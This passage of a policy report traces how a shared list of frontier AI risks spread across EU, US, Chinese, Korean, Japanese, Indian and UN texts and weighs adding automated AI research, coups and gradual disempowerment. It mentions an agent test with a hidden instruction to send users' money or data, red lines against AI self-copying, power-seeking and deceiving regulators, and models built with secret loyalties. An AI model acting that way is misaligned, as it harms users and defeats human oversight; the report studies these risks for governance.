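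This is good evidence that companies want the same rules everywhere, but weak evidence that they chose which risks those rules cover. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane asks for mutual recognition but names none of the dangers on the standard list. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, likewise finds an emerging consensus on a method, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. It counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of that consensus.

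### Safety institutes and the tests they buy

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Their international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's joint documents mostly don't support the idea that the list spread through it, even though the institutes' staff design tests together.

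The *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first joint text on the subject. It says that assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things, but it names no risks that members must assess and leaves them free to follow their own frameworks. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Office coordinated the text with Britain. The first draft of the EU code listed six risks that same month, so the AI Office could have proposed that list, but the final statement does not include one.

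The network's third joint test, published in July 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Of these, only cybersecurity is on the standard list. The institutes' main aim was to learn how to test agents. In one kind of task, an agent opened a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. The institutes ran the fraud and leak tasks in nine languages.

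The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The exercise had officials from several governments work on one of the four risks, but it gives no sign that they persuaded each other to adopt the other three.

The network has since moved further from naming dangers and now concentrates on measurement. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose and run tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of a model's tendencies, attempts to break its safeguards, and studies of how much it helps people, which are the methods evaluators most need for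 weapons and loss of control.

The guidance does pass on a small part of the EU code by citing, in a footnote, the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. Some members also assume the usual risk categories. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute advises evaluators to publish as much as they can but to withhold CBRN and cyber datasets. The network has therefore had a well-documented influence on methods but only a weak influence on the list.

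Procurement records are much better evidence. In spring 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help in assessing general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value at €9.08 million. The European Commission's notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), divides the work into six contracts. Four match the code's specified risks exactly: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth pays for software to test agents.

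MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May, ten weeks before the final code came out, so the four subjects were already settled enough for the AI Office to spend money on them. The Office had also considered major accidents, discrimination, privacy and disinformation, which BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* lists among the categories for one workshop.

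Besides running tests, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office on each risk to work out how harm could happen and what thresholds should apply. They then build evaluations that only the Commission can use. The code lets developers set their own tiers of capability, so these thresholds could become the Office's standard for judging them.

The same contractors also work for other governments. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI among the organisations that will do the work on CBRN risks over three years. SecureBio's own announcement (2026) says it already had a contract for biological evaluations with CAISI, the American testing centre. SecureBio will add its Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's assessments. Both the California report and the international report cite OpenAI's o3 result on that test.

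One organisation's test informs policy in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento. This is strong evidence that buying tests keeps the list in place, since a risk is hard to drop once testing for it has a budget and a three-year contract. It is weaker evidence of how the list first formed, because the AI Office bought tests for subjects that the code's drafters had already chosen.

### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

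In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, were among those who signed a statement on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Under the statement, no system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
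- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The statement covers three of the four standard risks. It includes deception of designers and regulators but not manipulation of the public. Like California's, its cyber entry covers only attacks that AI carries out by itself. This is probably a coincidence, since California's legislature did not narrow its cyber clause until September 2025.

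TC260 published the first version of China's framework six months after the Beijing meeting. It warns of AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seizes control. These risks are close to the first two red lines in the Beijing statement, but the wording differs, and the framework's weapons entry follows an American executive order rather than the statement. The statement may have made these subjects more acceptable to Chinese officials, but the texts don't show that TC260 used it.

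The evidence about the people involved is better. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. It traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s. These scientists gained standing at home when prominent Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

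Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues see this as ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty. They note that academics are one of the main channels for policy ideas in China, and that Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

They also caution that the association mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself, and that the government's support probably comes more from a wish to join international discussions than from fear of catastrophe. In June 2025, they found that the association had not yet turned its foreign contacts into domestic safety policy. Three months later, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The order of events suggests that the experts had some influence, but others were advising the regulator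 too.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, is the most visible link between the two sides. Kwan Yee Ng, a Concordia staff member, was in the writing group for the 2026 international report. Concordia also helped write and organise *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Tse, Yao, Xue and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Zhou Bowen sat on its steering committee with Bengio, Russell and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of Western AI developers.

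The evidence of influence on Chinese research is strong, because Concordia works on both sides and co-wrote the Shanghai framework, which is the Chinese document closest to the standard list. The evidence of influence on the regulator is moderate at best, because TC260 kept its own much broader structure.

### Did drafters simply face the same evidence?

Drafters could have thought of weapons without any of these channels. Governments controlled chemical, biological and nuclear weapons long before AI, and anyone who asks how software could help kill thousands of people will soon think of pathogens and attacks on power grids. Two drafting teams that had never met could easily both list "biological attacks" and "cyberattacks" first.

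Legislators in any country could also have read the same test results, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Bommasani and colleagues cite, and reached the same conclusion about what to regulate.

Evidence alone would have produced a different list. The January 2025 international report presented clearer evidence of harm from scams and bias than from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, yet the standard list consists largely of those last three. Drafters must therefore have shared the view that the worst possible outcomes matter more than the best-documented ones.

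The evidence also depends partly on the list, because companies and governments test mainly for dangers they have already named. If the AI Office had bought evaluations of explosives or surveillance instead, drafters would have more evidence about those risks.

Three comparisons can help to separate copying from independent work:

| Comparison | Sign of copying | Sign of independent work | What happened |
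|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same phrases, including mistakes | The same subjects in different words | Recital 110 copies the G7 code; the EU code and SB 53 share subjects but little wording |
| Timing | A change soon after another document appears | A change soon after new evidence appears | New York switched to California's definition; US and Chinese texts gave loss of control more attention after the break-ins of 2026 |
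| Omissions | The same unexplained gaps | Gaps that vary with local concerns | The EU's four risks and the state laws both omit ordinary explosives, but differ on manipulation |

Shared wording is the most reliable of the three signs of copying, because two people rarely invent the same odd phrase. Its absence is only weak evidence against copying, since a careful drafter can take an idea and rewrite it. Timing can mislead, because a single event may cause both a new document and new evidence. Shared omissions suggest copying only when there was a good reason to include the missing item.

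Drafting records would be better evidence of how the list spread than any comparison of finished texts. The second draft of the EU code named some of the documents its drafters had consulted. If California's legislature or TC260 published similar notes, with the reason for each entry, researchers could see whether each one came from a test result or another government's text. Interviews with drafters, like those in the study of the Chinese association, are the next best source.

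On present evidence, independent reasoning could explain why biological weapons and cyberattacks appear on almost every list, but it explains the details much less well. The 50-casualty threshold shared by three states came from copying, and the habit of adding "radiological and nuclear" to lists whose public evidence is mainly biological probably did too. Loss of control falls between these cases, because it entered government lists in 2023, when the worry rested mostly on theory, and gained much stronger evidence later.

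### Where the list took hold only in part

South Korea, Japan, India and the United Nations had access to the same evidence and several of these channels, but none adopted the whole standard list. The evidence and the channels are therefore not enough to explain how the list spread, and an explanation also has to consider each document's purpose.

#### South Korea

South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments and belongs to the institutes' network. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained above a computation threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as the American figure, and added other conditions. The Act doesn't specify which risks developers must look for.

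The main list in South Korea's law names areas where AI could do serious harm, such as health care, hiring, loans, transport and energy. It includes nuclear power because an AI system might help run a plant, whereas the EU code's nuclear entry concerns a model that helps someone attack people or cause an accident. South Korea has adopted the frontier laws' method more fully than the list of risks they cover. The science ministry can specify how developers carry out their safety duties, so it could still introduce the standard list through official guidance.

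#### Japan

Japan chaired the G7 when the group wrote the Hiroshima code, one of the main sources of the list's wording, and helped lead the institutes' 2025 joint test, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). If contact with the list were enough to make a country put it into law, Japan would be among the most likely to do so.

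Japanese officials accepted the G7 list as guidance for a few companies but did not build their national law around it. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mainly encourages research and use. The dangers it mentions are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and it sets no penalties for developers. The longer G7 list applies through Japan's voluntary guidelines for business, which ask developers of advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima code.

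#### India

India offers a direct test of whether overlapping authorship helped spread the list. Bengio's January 2025 report names Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, as India's nominee to its advisory panel. Ravindran then chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025.

The guidelines list six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Three of these closely match terms in the international report, which is moderate evidence that Ravindran brought the report's classification to the guidelines. But the guidelines have no separate entry for CBRN weapons. They put more emphasis on deepfakes and harm to women and children, and they call for risk assessment based on evidence of harm in India.

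The choice fits the government's stated priorities. In a foreword to the 2026 international report, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw supports testing for dangerous capabilities but writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion". He also asks for fair access to computing power and data. A country that mostly uses models built elsewhere has more control over how companies deploy them than over how developers test them.

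#### The United Nations

The UN's scientific panel is the hardest case to explain if a few experts spread the list to every body they join. Bengio co-chairs the panel, but its preliminary report has separate sections on the environment, human rights and child safety, unlike the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

The two bodies have different instructions. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI and asked it to serve all member states, many of which have no frontier developer to regulate. The panel also has 40 members and two chairs, so no single expert can set its agenda. In this case, governments' instructions affected the list more than the choice of leaders did.

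## Risks left off the list and the case for adding them

Japan, India and the UN's scientific panel all discussed risks outside the standard list. Researchers who try to catalogue every AI risk find many more, and two of their catalogues show how selective the list is.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing classifications of AI risk. The researchers screened nearly 8,000 titles and abstracts, used machine learning to decide when to stop looking, and asked experts what they had missed. The March 2026 version of the paper draws on 74 documents, which together name 1,725 risks. The researchers sorted most of these into 24 types.

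Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and searched academic databases for work on large-scale harm. Three reviewers narrowed 1,781 documents to 86, which yielded 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing sources, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility.

A rough matching leaves most of both catalogues uncovered:

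| Standard list | Slattery and colleagues' 24 types | Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Warfare |
| Offensive cyber capability | Same entry as CBRN | Security |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | Control |
| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Information; democracy |
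| No match | 19 types, including privacy, inequality and environmental harm | 8 categories, including power, discrimination and the economy |

The catalogue's entry on dangerous capabilities names eight of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for in 2023, so it repeats material from one of the standard list's sources. Uuk and Slattery also worked on each other's papers.

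Neither catalogue rates how likely or severe its risks are, so a short list could be right if its four entries are much worse than everything else. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in late 2025 by asking 272 experts to judge the 24 types over three rounds. In each round the experts could see their peers' reasons and revise their answers.

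The experts estimated that if governments and companies carried on as usual, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralisation of power. With "pragmatic" precautions, they still put five types of risk above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three are not on the standard list.

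The percentages are much less reliable than the comparison. In the survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a bad recession could cause that loss without killing anyone. Experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger may think it worse than others do. Still, the survey does not show a wide gap in severity between the listed risks and the worst of the unlisted ones.

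### Five tests for a new entry

Drafters seldom explain why they left a risk out, but their published criteria and the arguments over discrimination and manipulation suggest five tests:

- **Severity:** could the risk cause harm on a catastrophic scale?
- **Frontier capability:** do the most capable models make it significantly worse than older ones do?
- **Measurement:** can a developer set a threshold and test a model against it?
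- **Causation:** does the harm come from the model itself more than from other people's decisions about how to use it?
- **Gap in the law:** is there no other law that deals with it?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes the first two tests. OpenAI's criteria require that a risk be measurable, and SB 53 requires that the model materially contribute to the harm. Nobody has a settled threshold for manipulation or loss of control, so the four risks already on the list don't all pass every test either, and it would be unfair to reject a new risk for failing one.

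The main candidates do roughly as follows:

| Candidate | Severity | Frontier capability | Measurement | Causation | Gap in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes, through other risks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration of power and coups | Yes | Largely | Only in part | Partly | Partly |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, if the theory is right | Yes | Not before release | Weak | Yes |
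| Discrimination and other rights harms | Disputed | Weak for bias, stronger for surveillance | Yes for bias | Partly | Small |
| Users' mental health | Only when added up | Weak | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Infrastructure accidents | Yes | Partly | Difficult | Partly | Small, except for shared failures |

### Automated AI research

Of the risks left off the list, automated AI research has the strongest case for being added. The fear is that AI systems will take over building better AI systems, that each generation will speed up the next, and that capabilities will advance faster than people can test and control them.

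For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI R&D among the most severe and urgent AI risks. University researchers were more sceptical than those from frontier companies that progress would become explosive.

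The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they identified through papers on self-improvement and an AI safety training programme. The headline number is also uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts 14 of the 25 as ranking automated AI research a serious or primary risk, based on a chart in Field and colleagues' study.

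#### Why current rules can miss it

Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the models best at coding or research for internal use. Their usual reasons were that releasing a model would help competitors and that serving customers uses computing power the company needs for research.

A developer can use a model it never releases to build the next one. *Comprehension Audits* points out that rules triggered by public deployment don't address this. Under the EU code, for example, the developer's main safety report is due before a model goes on the market, as Zacherl's copy shows.

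SB 53 does better by requiring large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a requirement that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) highlights. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk still applies, so a company whose research suddenly runs five times faster has nothing to assess unless it can foresee one of the listed kinds of disaster.

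#### The companies' thresholds

Three developers have already tried to say when automated research becomes dangerous. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared their wording:

| Company | Version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" after the company used a model to speed up AI development |
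| Anthropic | April 2026 | Progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI also has a lower tier, which a model reaches when its effect matches giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic has since changed its threshold.

Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's fivefold speedup and Anthropic's doubling can amount to the same thing, although OpenAI's number looks far more permissive. Anthropic's doubling applies over a year, so a company that meets it makes two years of normal progress in one and gains an extra year. OpenAI's speedup applies over "several months". If that means three, the company makes 15 months of normal progress in that time, which also gains it an extra year.

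They propose a common threshold: progress at least five times faster than the old trend for at least three months. To check it, an auditor would take a developer's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate:

speed-up = (rise in score ÷ time between models) ÷ normal yearly rise

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 161 on the company's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 for older Claude models.

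Mythos therefore fell well short of the proposed threshold, but the pace was already above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic's rule applies to progress over a full year and depends on whether automation was the cause. The scores don't establish the full-year pace or its cause. More computing power could produce the same jump.

The proposed threshold also works only in hindsight, because it measures how quickly a company produced its latest model, before that model could help with research. Anterola and colleagues accept this and offer the threshold as a minimum that every company should be able to agree to.

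#### Doubts about adding it

Faster AI research harms people only through the models it produces, when they help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape control, and those risks are already on the list. Anterola and colleagues say nobody can yet model how automated research would lead to harm, because nothing like it has happened. Conitzer (2026) likewise argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

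Field and colleagues' interviewees were split on whether regulators should set "red lines". One of them, quoted in *Comprehension Audits*, complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people are worried about. This objection applies to red lines based on benchmark scores.

Others suspect a sales pitch. Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement on 4 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scientific American noted that the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who said the big AI companies were joining a "hype train". Anthropic could still be right, but a possible motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want evidence from outsiders.

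The point about indirect harm is the most serious of these, but it leaves out how much the other safeguards depend on time. The EU code suggests a minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. OpenAI also uses four weeks as its example of how quickly a company above its threshold might produce a whole new generation of model. At that speed, testers would finish checking one model for cyber and weapons risks just as its successor appeared.

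Signatories to the EU code must forecast their models' progress on each specified risk. A separate entry would therefore also ensure that the AI Office learns when each signatory expects its models to automate its research, which is not guaranteed now.

#### Proposals in 2026

Some American proposals go further than the EU. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. His essay calls for mandatory testing for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This list is close to the standard one, but has automated research in place of manipulation.

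Anthropic's draft bill, as reporters described it in October, did not list recursive self-improvement. But the SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Ziosi and her colleagues say in their Carnegie report on SB 53 that California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement too. If drafters add one risk to the list in the next few years, it will probably be this one.

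### Concentration of power and AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known argument about coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do those people's jobs would remove that check. The three researchers worry about:

- leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them
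- insiders at an AI company who build a secret loyalty into models that an army or government later uses
- a small group with sole access to models far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design

No one has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is mostly argument and expert opinion. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, 23.5% of experts put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. It was also one of the worries Field and colleagues heard most often.

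A critic could reply that the danger depends on who controls a model and what restrains them, which testing the model can't reveal. The same system might be safe in a ministry that answers to parliament but dangerous if controlled by a general who plans to dissolve parliament. The critic could also object that coups are illegal everywhere.

The legal point is weak, because leaders of successful coups rarely face prosecution. The point about testing is stronger, but it doesn't apply to secret loyalties, because these would be part of the model and auditors could look for them in its training data and behaviour.

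Adding a broad entry on power would also create a conflict of interest. Most policy instruments leave the first assessment to the developer, whose own executives are among those who might gain too much power. The EU code names concentration of power as an example for signatories to consider, so a chief executive's staff would judge whether their employer was becoming too powerful. A narrower rule would work better, such as one requiring outside auditors to look for secret loyalties and check who inside the company can use its most capable unreleased models.

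### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without a coup or a rebellious AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to take part.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers earn less, and companies have less reason to make things for them. Likewise, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

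These changes would reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence the politicians who might otherwise protect those workers. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose out to competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up comfortable but powerless, or in the worst case unable to afford food, or land that AI companies could use more profitably.

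So far this is mainly a theory. The 2026 international report found no effect on overall employment, though it did find early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their jobs can strike, vote and organise, and earlier societies often changed the course of a new technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to fail because the pressure comes from several directions at once, but they can't show that it would fail.

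Jedlička's paper predicts that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden and serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is a reason to doubt the slow and orderly decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a much weaker reason to be reassured.

The main obstacle to adding gradual loss of control to a list that governs AI developers is practical. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this risk has no single agent or defining event behind it, so much of the work of managing it has to happen after a model leaves the developer. A company can't test before release whether its model will reduce workers' share of national income ten years later. Governments could track that share themselves and respond through taxes, labour law and competition policy, and adding an entry to the EU code would do little to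 help.

### Discrimination, mental health and infrastructure

These harms are less closely tied to the newest models, and other laws cover more of them. But each includes something the standard list could miss.

The EU removed discrimination from its list, which raised arguments for and against including it. A single biased model could affect thousands of workplaces, but much simpler software discriminates too. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also rated health care as highly vulnerable to discrimination.

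Mass surveillance fits the tests better than biased hiring does, so it would be the easier rights harm to defend as a frontier risk. A government that wants to read everyone's messages has always needed an enormous number of people to do it, and a capable model could do their work. The EU code already lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the sources of systemic risk.

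The argument for adding mental health harms depends on the number of users. If 500 million people talk to a chatbot every week and one in 100,000 comes to serious harm, 5,000 people are harmed. These harms would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because each would be a separate incident.

Experts ranked over-reliance on AI and unsafe use eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth of 24 for severity. The harm seems to depend more on how a company designs its chatbot, and whom it lets use it, than on whether the model is the most capable available. Consumer protection law and rules like China's on human-like AI services are therefore a better fit than a new entry on the list. The EU code gives developers 15 days to report serious harm to a person's mental health, so the AI Office could learn of individual cases without one.

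Accidents in critical infrastructure are a more surprising omission. Recital 110 lists major accidents first among its examples of systemic risk, but the EU code's cyber entry covers only attacks. If an AI agent balancing a power grid forecasts demand incorrectly and blacks out a region, none of the code's four specified risks clearly applies unless people have also lost the ability to direct the model or shut it off.

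Regulators of energy, transport and banking already have rules for accidents, and a utility can refuse to connect a model it doesn't trust. These regulators are less able to notice when dozens of utilities rely on the same model and could all make the same mistake on the same day. The international report covered such "single points of failure" until its 2026 edition dropped them. Slattery and colleagues found risks from AI systems interacting with one another in only 7% of the documents they reviewed. An AI regulator that knew which models infrastructure companies depend on could fill this gap without asking developers to predict every accident.

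### Long lists and short lists

Adding every candidate risk would make the existing entries harder to enforce, because the new ones would compete for many of the same testers. Testing for the listed risks is still unfinished, even for biological weapons, which have been on nearly every list since 2023. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covered every step of an attack, had support beyond one company, and wasn't already too easy for current models.

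Long lists can also achieve little. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scored 21 laws, standards and other governance documents on eight groups of risk. In 58% of the combinations of document and risk group, the document didn't address the risk at all, and in another 30% it only mentioned it. Just 2% had both substantive provisions and a means of enforcing them. These scores come from one post and depend on a judgement of what counts as substantive, but China's framework has the same problem, listing nearly 30 risks but imposing few binding duties.

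A short list influences which risks people pay to study. In the AI Office's tender for testing, each of the code's four risks got its own contract, while discrimination, surveillance and many other risks might all have to share a single contract for "sociotechnical risks". Companies and safety institutes don't appear to publish their testing budgets by risk, so it is hard to say how uneven the spending is overall.

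Staff at the MIT AI Risk Repository had a language model rate how well about 1,000 policy documents, most of them American federal proposals, covered different AI risks. Security flaws, weak governance, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency received the most coverage. Power centralisation and environmental harm were among the five risks that received the least. The researchers warn that the model sometimes overstated coverage when documents used general language about governance.

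This suggests that some omissions matter more than others. A risk such as privacy can be missing from the frontier lists and still get plenty of attention elsewhere. Power centralisation is missing from both the standard list and most other policy documents, although experts rate it almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks.

Drafters could require tiers and evaluations only where usable tests exist, and ask developers for basic facts about the other risks. For example, developers could report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly that share is rising, and who can use their best unreleased models. This information would be easy to collect and would help outsiders judge the risks from both automated research and the concentration of power. A reporting requirement might also meet less resistance than a ban, since almost all of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed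 supported measures based on transparency.
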